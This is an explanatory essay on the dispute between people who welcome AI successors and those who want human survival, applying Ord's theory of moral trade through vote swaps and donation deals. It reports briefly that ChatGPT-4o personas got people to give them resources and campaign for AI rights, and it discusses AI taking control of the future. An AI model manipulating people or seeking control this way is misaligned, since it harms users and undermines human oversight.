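# Moral trade between those who want human survival and those who welcome AI successors

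## Who are the two camps, and what do they disagree about?

Successionism is the view that AI systems should take over from humans as the world's main agents or main bearers of value. Some successionists expect humans to live on afterwards, and some would accept human extinction. Humanists, as the term is used here, want humans to survive and keep a secure place in the future, whether or not humans control all of it. The two camps could fight over this, or they could look for bargains that both prefer to a fight. Such bargains would be moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences in moral outlook. What the camps could offer each other depends on what each side wants, and people within each camp want different things.

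### The successionists

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism". Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed, as Sigal Samuel recounts in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). To call someone speciesist is to say that their preference for their own species is, like racism, a bias with no moral justification.

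Before Page, the roboticist Hans Moravec had called future machines our progeny, "mind children" who would be "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI system by reward), similarly expects people to guide AI and then let it become its own being, as parents do with their children. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who opposes successionism, includes both statements in a collection of successionist quotations in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*.

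Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, argued for the idea from physics. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He holds that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, that life and intelligence result from this tendency, and that people should help it along by building advanced AI as fast as they can. E/acc therefore has, in Verdon's words, "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The argument has a gap, because a tendency in nature is not in itself a reason to assist it. Verdon nevertheless has influential supporters. The investor Marc Andreessen lists e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. Neither fact shows that Andreessen or Tan is a successionist, and in his own manifesto, which Kulveit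 quotes, Andreessen writes that humans will always be the masters of technology.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has developed the view at greater length in his "Worthy Successor" project. According to a Wired report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argues that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a mind so capable and wise that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself" in humanity's place. About 100 people attended a symposium on the idea, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025).

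Faggella convened another, by invitation only, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and Samuel attended. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff of think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Faggella asked the audience to picture consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch carrying it. He asked why humans should insist on holding the flame if AI could carry it much further and have kinds of experience that humans cannot imagine. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived. He said that AI systems have learned from human writing, so something of the human spirit would live on in them.

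Faggella's view requires the successor to be *worthy*. An AI that wiped out humanity and then did nothing of value would be a disaster by his standards too. Guests on his podcast, The Trajectory, interpret the idea even more broadly. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, said there that he hopes the successor will be a wiser civilisation with AI as a set of tools for thinking more clearly, which most humanists could accept.

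Some people, such as Musk, are hard to place in either camp. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader, as Ginevra Davis explains in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, is the small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and then falls idle. Davis traces Musk's worry to a 2012 conversation in which he told Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that a colony on Mars would insure humanity against catastrophe on Earth, and Hassabis answered that a hostile AI could follow the colonists there. By April 2025 Musk thought the bootloader description increasingly apt. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), took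 the post to mean that the world's richest man is ready to replace humans with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interprets it more mildly, as a recasting of his old warning by someone who still worries about AI safety. Musk did not say in the post what would happen to humans, which is what a humanist would most want to know.

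### Succession in control and succession in experience

Separating two kinds of succession clears up much of the confusion. In the first, AI systems take *control* of the future and make the large decisions without human direction. In the second, AI systems become the only ones left to *experience* anything, so whatever is good or bad in the universe happens to them. Either could happen without the other. Humans might live comfortably for a million years under AI government, or the last humans might set rules that a machine civilisation carries out after they are gone.

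Control succession also comes in degrees. At the mild end, AI might replace parts of a bureaucracy, because a society could check an AI official for corruption in ways it cannot check a person. At the extreme end, humans would no longer decide even how to run their own lives.

In late 2026, the argument in San Francisco was mostly about control, under the name "handover". In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes handover as humanity surviving but entrusting its direction to AI, and names the blogger Scott Alexander as a defender of one version. If Alexander had strong assurance that a godlike AI was on humanity's side, he would see little reason not to ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Others hold the view without enthusiasm. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that he didn't prefer permanent human disempowerment, but thought it was the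 most likely alternative to everyone dying.

| View | Who steers | Who is left to experience the future | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans | Humans, perhaps alongside AIs | Brad Carson, a former congressman, who told the New York symposium that AI can be "just a tool" |
| Handover | AI | Humans, perhaps alongside AIs | Scott Alexander, as Teslo reads him |
| Transhumanism | Enhanced or uploaded descendants of humans | The same descendants | Several guests at the New York symposium |
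| Full succession | AI | AI, with human extinction acceptable | The AI company researcher whom Samuel met there |

Someone who wants humans to hand control to AIs and still flourish belongs to both camps, as a successionist about control and a humanist about survival. This person has much less to bargain over with an ordinary humanist than the researcher in the bottom row does.

Transhumanists also complicate the two-camp picture. Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the industry, objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label spares most of Silicon Valley from criticism. Torres holds that many technologists reject AI successors yet want "posthumans" to supplant the biological species soon. These posthumans would be transformed versions of us, or at least of those who could get transformed. A biologist at Samuel's table in New York said openly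 that only a select group would make it through. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) gives the example of the investor Peter Thiel. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the human race should endure, Thiel hesitated at length before saying yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres is right that a promise to preserve "humanity" means little until somebody says what counts as human, but it still matters to people alive today whether they would be transformed or replaced.

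### What humanists want to protect

Humanists tend to speak of saving "humanity", a word that covers at least four things.

Some care most about the people now alive, while others care most about the survival of the species. A future in which everyone now alive lives a long and happy life, has no children, and leaves the world to machines would not harm any of them in any obvious way, but those who care most about the species would consider it a total loss. Conversely, a takeover that killed billions and kept a few thousand breeding humans in comfort would preserve the species but save almost none of the people now alive.

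A third group cares about human values, such as love, curiosity, fairness or humour, which could in principle outlive the species. The AI company researcher in New York appealed to a similar idea when he said that the human spirit would survive in machines that had learned from human text. Few humanists find this consoling, because an AI system can reproduce what people wrote about love without loving anything. But a humanist who cares *only* about values has no principled reason to refuse a successor that really did have them.

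The fourth thing is human control. Carson pleaded for it at the symposium, and it is the one most at stake in the dispute over handover. People can want control for its own sake, because they value self-government, or to protect the other three things, because they think beings who have lost all power will always depend on someone else's goodwill.

Pope Leo's 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is the best-known recent statement on the humanist side. In the passage Samuel quotes, the Pope warns that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity and says that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". This asks for more than survival, since a species could survive without remaining human in the Pope's sense. Samuel places this response within the common "pro-human" position, which accepts technology for curing disease but rejects it for enhancing people, and finds it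 an inadequate guide to the future. Humans have always changed; farming, for example, altered the shape of the human jaw. Samuel wants a humanism that helps people decide which changes are worth making.

### The arguments

Successionists start from a principle that many humanists accept, that suffering and joy matter equally whoever feels them. If skin colour and species are irrelevant, it is hard to see why the material a mind runs on should matter. If AI systems can have experiences, and can have more and better ones across far more of the universe than humans could reach, a future full of such minds might contain vastly more good than a human one.

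Humanists usually answer that nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything. If AI systems feel nothing, handing them the universe puts out Faggella's flame for good. Kulveit warns that humans understand so little about consciousness and value that they may destroy things they have not yet understood. The analogy with earlier moral progress is also flawed, because nobody already inside the circle of concern had to leave when reformers widened it to take in women, other races, or animals. One can grant AI systems full moral standing and still see no case for replacing anyone. Samuel goes further and denies that one species could be worth more than another from any cosmic vantage point, because value is always value *to* someone, and humans are valuable to humans. That last reply is weaker than it looks, because a world of conscious AIs would be valuable to those AIs.

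Another successionist argument is that humans ten thousand years from now may resemble us as little as an AI would, in body and in outlook. A person who feels no special tie to those remote descendants has no evident reason to prefer them to machines that people built and taught. Moravec's description of machines as our children is part of this argument. Humanists can accept the prediction and still resist the conclusion, because parents love their children for how they are related rather than for any resemblance, and each generation can have some say in how far the next one changes. Kulveit observes that most people want their own children to inherit the future, which leaves force and trickery as the main routes to succession.

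Another argument is that AI would govern better than humans. Human government has a mixed record, and humans who stayed in charge of billions of feeling machines might treat them atrociously. Kulveit replies that people are far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually or collectively, so they should work on becoming wiser first. If a much wiser humanity chose to hand over control after long reflection, that would be different from being forced to by commercial competition. He also cautions against mistaking persuasiveness for moral insight. Some personas of ChatGPT-4o, an older chatbot, got people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, but few people would want that system to run the world.

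The humanists' best argument is that extinction can't be undone, whereas a surviving humanity could still choose a successor later. A careful successionist may reply that this justifies only delay. Kulveit partly agrees, since he allows that some future humanity might want some kind of handover. But he objects when people defend the modest claim that a form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the succession now likely to happen is good. The two camps are closer on this point than their slogans suggest, and disagree about when a handover should happen and who would have to be satisfied first.

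Humanists also appeal to consent. They argue that a few thousand people in one industry have no authority to end or subordinate a species whose other members object. Successionists can point out that majorities have often been wrong about whose interests count, and that the AIs in question have no vote. This is a fair defence of holding the successionist view, but it does little to justify acting on it without everyone else's consent.

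Finally, some humanists reject the successionist's terms of debate. They hold that people may defend themselves and their families without first proving that they are the best possible use of their atoms, and may look after their own corner of the universe because it is theirs. This view has something healthy in it, but the principle has no obvious limit. A powerful AI could claim the same right over as much of the universe as it could hold, and so could the founders of an AI company who are attached to the AI they built. Anyone who defends humanity this way therefore also needs a rule about where one party's corner ends and the next begins.

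### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit mainly asks why people would come to believe successionism, and sets aside whether it is true. His explanation begins with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Most people who build AI have heard the argument that minds much more powerful than ours might escape our control, yet they keep building it and think of themselves as good. Other pressures add to the discomfort: grief that human skill and achievement will stop mattering, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side, and the habit of assuming that new technology makes life better, which has served people well for a few centuries.

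A story that relieves this tension will spread whether or not it is true. Successionism is ideal for this because it makes the builder a hero, puts him on the right side of history and promises a good future. It draws on existing ideas and attitudes, such as disgust at human cruelty, the language of civil rights, the image of AI as humanity's child, and the belief that history runs in one direction. Kulveit thinks its appeal grows stronger the closer a person is to building AI. He adds that AI systems may now pass such ideas on, usually in softer versions about partnership between humans and machines. In his view, successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension, and many more people tell themselves that it is better for the good side to build the technology first.

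Kulveit illustrates the mechanism with quotations but does not measure it, so it remains a plausible conjecture. One commenter on the essay complained that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and said one could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who predict doom, and had notes for a piece on them.

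The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. But if Kulveit's account is right, the fact that many clever people close to AI find succession appealing is weak evidence in its favor, since they would find it appealing whether or not they were right. Humanists' strong attachment to their own kind is weak evidence for a similar reason, because evolution gave it to them long before any of them had an argument for it. How people came to their goals hardly matters for a bargain, because someone who reached a goal through wishful thinking will pursue it just as hard as someone who reasoned their way to it.

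### How many people hold each view

In the polling so far, the public is heavily on the humanist side. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies would count as successes. By Teslo's summary, 68% want humans to make all major decisions, 67% view an AI-run future negatively, and 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. In the same survey, 72% oppose legal rights for AI, and 45% want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.

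These figures measure attitudes to control and rights, not how many people would welcome an AI successor if humans died out, though that idea is probably no more popular than comfortable survival under AI rule. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the subject of extinction. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But the answers reflect fear as well as values, and a successionist who expected a bad successor could also answer yes. Faggella knows that his view is unpopular. He told Carson they were in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

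Wording matters a good deal in such polls. In the Blue Rose survey, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Two months earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had found that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it. A button that ends the worry immediately may be more tempting than a policy, and it would be rash to read either result as a settled demand.

The evidence on how many AI developers welcome AI successors consists of impressions. Teslo has overheard people say that the disappearance of all humans would be acceptable if something better followed, but thinks that successionism is not a common position and that most want humanity to survive. Samuel, who met successionists at their own gathering, says that the view is no longer fringe. Both can be right, since a small group may have a lot of influence, but a gathering of successionists is a poor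 place to judge how common they are. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed AI developers off the record, and *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* reports that only "a few" hope for a world of machines. Headlines can make the numbers seem larger. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on an essay in which David A. Price calls such people the "cheerful apocalyptics", but the article itself describes some industry figures as "pretty okay with" humanity's replacement, which is well short of hoping for it.

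Handover has far more support than extinction. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours handover, along with a larger share of people inside the AI companies. This is one observer's guess about a community with no clear membership, but if it is even roughly right, the most common disagreement between AI insiders and the public is about who will be in charge, and both sides want humans to live.

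### Disputes about the present and about the far future

Three of the disagreements are about what people should do now, and the first is over speed. Verdon wants advanced AI as soon as possible, while many humanists want a slowdown or a halt. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids handing power to AI and is no worse than handing it over. If he is right, humanists who insist on human control also have to win the argument about speed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in late November 2026 that neither he nor his company supports handover. Connor Williams doesn't believe him, because of what Amodei has written and what other Anthropic leaders have said.

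The second disagreement is over alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The successionists Samuel describes think it is wrong to bind a possibly superior being to human values, which is what most AI companies are trying to do. But they still have to care what AI systems value, because a successor has to be worthy, and someone has to make sure it is before it takes over.

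The third disagreement is over AI rights, where the camps are less clearly divided. The public opposes AI rights by a wide margin, but Kulveit, a committed humanist, thinks that flatly denying AI moral standing is unsound and will not last.

The long-term disputes are about what humans should eventually become and who should get to use the stars. Davis imagines a future in which digital descendants control most resources and the remaining humans play a minor part. Whether that is a tragedy depends on which of the four things a humanist wants to protect. Someone who wants everyone now alive to have a good life loses nothing if machines settle a distant galaxy, but someone who wants humans to steer the whole future loses nearly everything. Many people on both sides also suspect that the first superintelligent systems will permanently decide who gets to use the stars, so for them a dispute about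 next year's training run is also a dispute about the long-term future.

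## How can people with opposed moral views both gain from a trade?

Trade depends on people wanting different things. Two children who prefer each other's packed lunches both gain by swapping. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) extended this idea to moral views. People who disagree about right and wrong seldom care about exactly the same things to the same degree, though they tend to treat each other as enemies. Ord argues that they can use these differences to reach outcomes that both consider morally better than what would happen without a trade. His examples concern diets, donations and votes, where mistakes do little harm and people can try again. A bargain between humanists and successionists would follow the same logic, with far more at stake.

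### Two trades

Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. He eats meat because it is a bit more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty, and that either may end the deal at any time. Paul would never have given up meat for the animals' sake, but in return for doing so, several hundred dollars a year now goes to poor people, which he thinks is well worth the inconvenience. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty and wouldn't have given 1% for the sake of the poor alone, but she is thrilled to have roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

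Paul has no objection to vegetarianism, and Victoria already cares somewhat about poverty, but people can also trade when their views directly conflict. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. An onlooker points out that their gifts will cancel out and that they both admire Oxfam. Each would still rather give their own $1,000 to their side's campaign. But each prefers $2,000 for Oxfam to two gifts that achieve nothing, so they both give to Oxfam.

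The deal can still work if the two planned to give different amounts. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 of it and still send $9,000 to the gun control charity. The two can also disagree about whose campaign is more effective. Suppose each believes that their own side achieves twice as much per dollar. Each then values the two opposed gifts the same as a single gift of $500 to their own side. Oxfam would get $2,000, so each should accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. More overconfidence would raise that threshold, but never above one half, because the opposed gifts can't be worth more to either of them than their own $1,000.

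Rebecca and Christopher's trade requires a cause outside their quarrel that they both like, such as Oxfam. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, argues that political polarisation destroys such common ground. When people's views on religion, vaccines and the climate all line up with their party, few causes remain that both sides like. Humanists and successionists do have some common ground, since neither Faggella nor his opponents want a worthless successor.

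### What counts as moral trade

Ord calls a moral trade *pure* when both parties consider the result morally better, as Rebecca and Christopher do, and *mixed* in all other cases. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because she would gain morally and the stranger would get money. Two charity directors who swap a car for a website redesign are not making a moral trade by Ord's definition, even if both think the swap makes the world better. They can trade because their charities need different things, and could do so even if their moral views were identical.

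Pelc defines moral trade more narrowly, as trade in which each party would prefer the other to share their view. If a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days, both gain, but Pelc classes this as ordinary trade because neither wants to change what the other does. Someone who likes raspberries is lucky to meet someone who likes blueberries, since they won't compete for the same fruit, but Victoria would be happier if Paul agreed with her about animals. Moral trade is therefore always second best to agreement. The dispute over succession fits Pelc's definition, so each camp would still have reason to try to convert the other after a bargain. A deal that left one side free to win converts and then demand new terms might not last.

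### Which deals are possible

Ord explains the theory with a graph. Each point on it is an option open to the two parties, acting separately or together. A point's height shows how choiceworthy the option is on the first party's moral view, and its distance to the right shows how choiceworthy it is on the second's. One point is the default, which is what will happen if they make no deal. A party who is free to refuse will turn down anything worse than the default by their own view, so the only deals available lie above the default and to its right. The best of these are Pareto optimal, which means no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other.

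Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each value a $1,000 gift to their own campaign at 10 points, one to the opposing campaign at minus 10, and one to Oxfam at 4.

| What they do | Value on Rebecca's view | Value on Christopher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Both fund their campaigns (the default) | 0 | 0 |
| Both give to Oxfam | 8 | 8 |
| Rebecca funds her campaign, Christopher gives to Oxfam | 14 | −6 |
| Christopher funds his campaign, Rebecca gives to Oxfam | −6 | 14 |

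The last two options are Pareto optimal, because any change from them makes somebody worse off. But the person left with −6 would reject either one, preferring no deal. Only the joint gift to Oxfam is better than the default on both views. A different default would allow different deals, so a bargain between the two camps depends heavily on what each expects to happen without one. Where several deals are possible, the parties also have to settle who gains more, which Ord leaves to bargaining theory.

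Sometimes no option seems to beat the default for both people. Say that Ann and Ben plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate good causes, and each values that plan at 5. They would achieve more as a team, but each values the other's cause less than their own. Working together on Ann's cause is worth 10 to Ann and 4 to Ben, and working together on Ben's is worth 4 to Ann and 10 to Ben, so each would refuse to join the other. If the choice came up every week, they could take turns.

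For a choice that comes up only once, Ord proposes a lottery. If Ann and Ben toss a fair coin and both work on the winner's cause, each can expect a value of 7, compared with 5 by default. The coin doesn't have to be fair, because any chance between one in six and five in six for Ann's cause gives both a higher expected value than the default. But the loser must honour the result after the toss, when they have a reason not to.

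Ann and Ben could avoid the gamble by using a side payment. Ben would work on Ann's cause, and in return Ann would move some of her yearly donations to a charity he prefers. If she loses 2 points by doing this and he gains 3, Ann ends up with 8 and Ben with 7. A lottery that gave Ann 8 would leave Ben with only 6. Ord expects side payments to do better than lotteries in most cases, because the parties can choose the direction of payment that gives the receiver the most relative to what the giver loses.

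The graph has only two axes, one for each party's view, so it can't show how a trade looks to anyone else. Ord warns that a moral trade is guaranteed to be better only by the views of the people who make it. Outsiders may think it makes the world worse, and if there are objective moral truths, it may be worse by those as well. Ord doubts that this would happen often, because he expects many trades to please outsiders too and thinks that if people's moral views are anywhere near the truth, satisfying them more fully will usually be an improvement. This is more reassuring about a world in which people of every outlook make many small trades than about a single large bargain between two camps, in which most people would have no part.

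### Who can take part

Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes and usually don't care who brings a good outcome about, so moral trade suits them. Deontologists believe that people have duties, and that some acts are wrong even when they lead to good results. They will refuse any trade that requires them to do such an act, but none of Ord's examples requires this. A deontologist who thinks it wrong to eat meat may also care much more about her own diet than about Paul's, and so have less to gain from a trade. Ord replies that if she avoids meat because animals suffer, she must see some value in other people causing less suffering.

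A deontologist might also object that an act has moral worth only when done for the right reason, and that Victoria now gives to the poor only because of a deal. Ord answers that the poor still get the money. He adds that every society gives people selfish reasons to behave morally, such as the threat of prison for murder, and few people think the resulting drop in murders is worthless.

Virtue ethicists are mainly concerned with character, and Paul doesn't become compassionate by giving up meat as part of a deal. Ord appeals to Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons. Paul's diet might in time make him care about animals, or he might go back to eating meat as soon as the deal ends. Ord offers no evidence about which is more likely.

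Consequentialists have the most obvious reasons to trade, but Ord notes in a footnote that they may also be the partners others trust least. Once a consequentialist has received her side of a bargain, she may be in a position where nobody can enforce the rest and her reputation is safe. Under most versions of consequentialism, it would then be wrong for her to keep her word if she could do more good by breaking it. A deontologist who thinks promise-breaking is wrong in itself would keep the deal. A successionist who would accept human extinction because something better might follow is reasoning as a consequentialist, so humanists could fairly ask whether that person would keep a promise that stood in the way. Successionists could ask the same of any humanist who believes that saving the species justifies almost anything.

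### Two kinds of trust

Ord regards lack of trust as the main practical obstacle to moral trade. One of the two problems he distinguishes is factual trust, which is confidence that the other party did what they promised. This is fairly easy to establish in ordinary trade, because the greengrocer hands over the apples as the customer hands over the money. But it is harder in a moral trade like Victoria and Paul's, because Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats.

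In the table above, once Christopher has sent his money to Oxfam, Rebecca can raise her result from 8 to 14 by secretly funding her campaign after all, which leaves him worse off than if they had made no deal. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat they are back at the default. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Ord suggests ordinary remedies. The parties can ask to see receipts, or renew the deal each year so that anyone who cheats loses future gains. No court will force Paul to eat lentils, but the parties can each deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if they break their word.

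Pelc models a similar case, in which a Democrat and a Republican each have $100. Each gains γ from every dollar given to their own party, loses γ from every dollar given to the other party, and gains α from every dollar spent on public parks. If both fund their parties, the gains and losses cancel to 0. If both give to the parks, each gets 200α, however large γ is. If one cheats by funding their party, the cheat gets 100γ + 100α and the honest partner gets 100α − 100γ. Stronger political feeling therefore doesn't reduce the value of a deal that both sides keep, but it makes cheating more tempting and being cheated more painful. Pelc concludes that committed partisans will find the trade less attractive, but his formula supports this only for partisans who doubt that the other side will keep the deal.

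Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing anyway. Victoria needs to believe that Paul was not about to give up meat, and Paul needs to believe that she was not about to give more to the poor. Receipts can't show this because they record only what happened, and contracts don't help either. A longer deal makes it harder to judge, because even Paul can't say what he would otherwise have been eating in ten years. Ord advises keeping deals short, perhaps a year, and making them with friends or people of known character.

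The problem of paying for something that would have happened anyway seldom arises in shops. As the blogger jefftk (2014) writes in *Counterfactual Trust*, nobody who buys milk worries that the shop would have given it away. He finds that when the problem does arise in ordinary dealings, the deal often looks like extortion, as when a neighbour asks for money not to build an extra storey that he may never have meant to build. The problem also arises with charities. A charity that says a certain sum will save a life is claiming that the life would otherwise be lost, though another donor might have paid.

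According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), it is especially hard to tell how much of a policy change by a government or large organisation is a concession and how much would have happened anyway. For example, an AI company that agreed to a year's delay in a trade with humanists might have needed that year anyway to finish a data centre.

### Vote swaps and cancelled donations

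The best-known trades of this kind among ordinary citizens took place in the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there, so a vote matters much more in a closely fought "swing" state than in a safe one. In 2000, some swing-state supporters of the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, feared that voting for him would help George W. Bush beat the Democrat, Al Gore. Nader also needed 5% of the national vote, from any state, for his party to qualify for federal funding. A Nader supporter in Florida could therefore promise to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in Massachusetts promised to vote for Nader. This trade left Nader's national total unchanged and moved a vote for Gore from a safe state to a swing state.

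Several websites matched voters for such swaps. One of them, voteswap2000.com, had been running for four days when California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, threatened its owners with prosecution. They and the owners of a similar site shut down their matching systems and sued. Seven years later, in *Porter v. Bowen*, Fisher (2007) held for a federal appeals court that Jones had violated their right to free speech. California had a valid interest in preventing fraud and corruption, but that did not justify disabling the swaps altogether. The full court declined to rehear the case, over a dissent by Kleinfeld (2008) in *Porter v. Jones*.

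The site had matched 5,041 people. Nobody knows how many of them kept their promises, because ballots are secret, and the owners told users they were relying on a stranger's word. The traders on both sides also wanted Bush to lose, so their success in finding partners is weak evidence of how bitter opponents would behave.

A later experiment estimated the size of both problems of trust. In 2016 the political scientist Alexander Coppock worked with TrumpTraders.org, which sought votes for Hillary Clinton from third-party supporters in swing states. The site randomly chose which of 4,500 such supporters to match with a partner in a safe state. Of those it matched, 57% voted for Clinton, compared with 25% of those it did not. So more than four in ten matched voters did not vote for Clinton, and about a quarter would have voted for her even without a deal. These figures necessarily rely on the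 voters' own reports. Still, a random comparison group can show what people would have done on average, though not what any individual would have done.

Repledge, a company co-founded by the law professor Eric Zolt, tried to build a market for trades like Rebecca and Christopher's. Zolt called it "Match.com for political opposites" (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2012). Supporters of opposing presidential candidates would pledge money and each name a charity. If one side pledged $1,000 and the other $700, $1,400 would go to the charities and the remaining $300 to the candidate whose supporters had pledged more. Donors would not have needed to trust each other to pay, because the company would put a hold on every donor's credit card until it had matched the pledges. Repledge had no way to tell whether a donor would have given to the candidate without the scheme.

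The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees US campaign finance, could not reach the four votes needed to approve the plan (*Advisory opinion request 2012-08*, 2012). The site closed before anyone traded, and Ord presumed this was because of the unresolved legal questions. A month after his article came out, the FEC approved a version for the 2016 election (*AO 2015-08*, 2015), but Repledge still never ran. Pelc attributes this to lack of funds and reports that in 2012 the founder had estimated the cost at $2 million, mostly for a system to handle card payments.

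The problem may not have been a lack of willing customers. In 2024, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting someone who planned to give $100 to the opposite one. When the cause was a party, 86% said they would agree to send both sums to a charity instead, compared with 73% when it was abortion. He then tried a harder test on 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of that year's presidential campaign, and 83% accepted, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderates.

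When asked for their main reservation, 27% of those offered the party deal said they didn't trust the other person to keep it, while only 4% felt they would be betraying their beliefs. On abortion, the figures were 23% and 12%. However, the money was imaginary, so respondents could sound reasonable without giving anything up. Pelc expected that reading about vote trading in Congress would make such deals seem normal, but people who read about it first were less willing to agree. That result should worry anyone who hopes to make moral trade respectable.

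Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, gives other reasons in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) why opposed donors so rarely agree to fund a shared cause instead. Each side may overrate its own campaign, and the less effective side may refuse any exchange rate that would reveal its weakness. Opposed charities also do some work that doesn't offset the other's. Planned Parenthood, for example, provides health services as well as lobbying for abortion rights. Some people give mainly to show which side they are on, which a joint gift to Oxfam wouldn't do.

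### Compromise instead of a fight

Without a deal, Rebecca and Christopher only waste $2,000. Tomasik considers a case closer to the dispute over succession, in which two sides will fight for total control if they don't reach a deal. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature as it is, racing animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Whichever side first controls an AI with general intelligence will shape the whole future. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of the race is 50 for each.

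Suppose instead that the welfarists agree to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, to choose those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and to keep some of every species. In Tomasik's example, this is worth about 60 to each side, and both get it for certain. Both gain because their most important wishes are different, and a compromise can satisfy those first. Such a deal would favour the powerful, because a side likely to win the race would demand more. Tomasik dislikes this but sees no way to avoid it.

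The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar claim, that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. Econlib (2009) called this wishful thinking, arguing that some parties may have a comparative advantage in conflict and that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight. Skill at fighting does not by itself rule out a deal, since a strong party can ask for a larger share. The second objection is harder to answer, because both sides have to accept a compromise, and a faction that enjoys the struggle or overrates its chances can block it.

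Other critics doubt that compromise can work on matters of principle. The philosopher Juha Räikkä quotes several of them, including Søren Holm, who thinks that compromise can resolve conflicts of interest but not deep conflicts of value. Holm may be right, but moral trade does not require the parties to resolve such conflicts, and Rebecca and Christopher still disagree about guns as much as they did before their deal.

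Some people, however, hold values so sacred that being offered a trade offends them. Tomasik notes that offering such people money tends to make them less willing to compromise, but they can become more willing if the other side gives up something it also holds sacred. Humanists who regard human survival as sacred would probably react badly if offered compensation for giving it up. They might listen if successionists also offered to give up something that mattered deeply to successionists.

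Repeated dealings make cooperation easier. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends helping people with other values when doing so requires little sacrifice. Its example is two clubs that promote rival text editors at a university fair. Each club can help to organise the fair or work only on its own booth. If both help, each gets a result worth 10 to it. If neither helps, each gets 7.5. If only one helps, it gets −2.5 and the other gets 20. At a single fair, each club does better by working on its own booth, whatever the other does. If the fair takes place every year, a club can stop helping a rival that didn't help in return, so both have a reason to help. Tomasik concedes that a race to control the first general AI is more like a single fair, since the winner need never deal with the loser again, but he thinks the many smaller steps on the way give the rivals chances to build up cooperation.

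Some agents gain nothing from compromise, even when both sides would keep their word. Tomasik describes an agent who wants to build the largest possible happy brain and believes that the brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the value of the whole, so it would rather toss a coin for everything. Two agents who value resources in simple proportion, and have no use for anything the other makes, also gain nothing, because each values half the universe for certain the same as an even chance of all of it. By contrast, people who care about human survival would gain a great deal by exchanging a gamble for a guarantee, because, as Tomasik points out, keeping Earth's present inhabitants alive would take very little of the resources in space.

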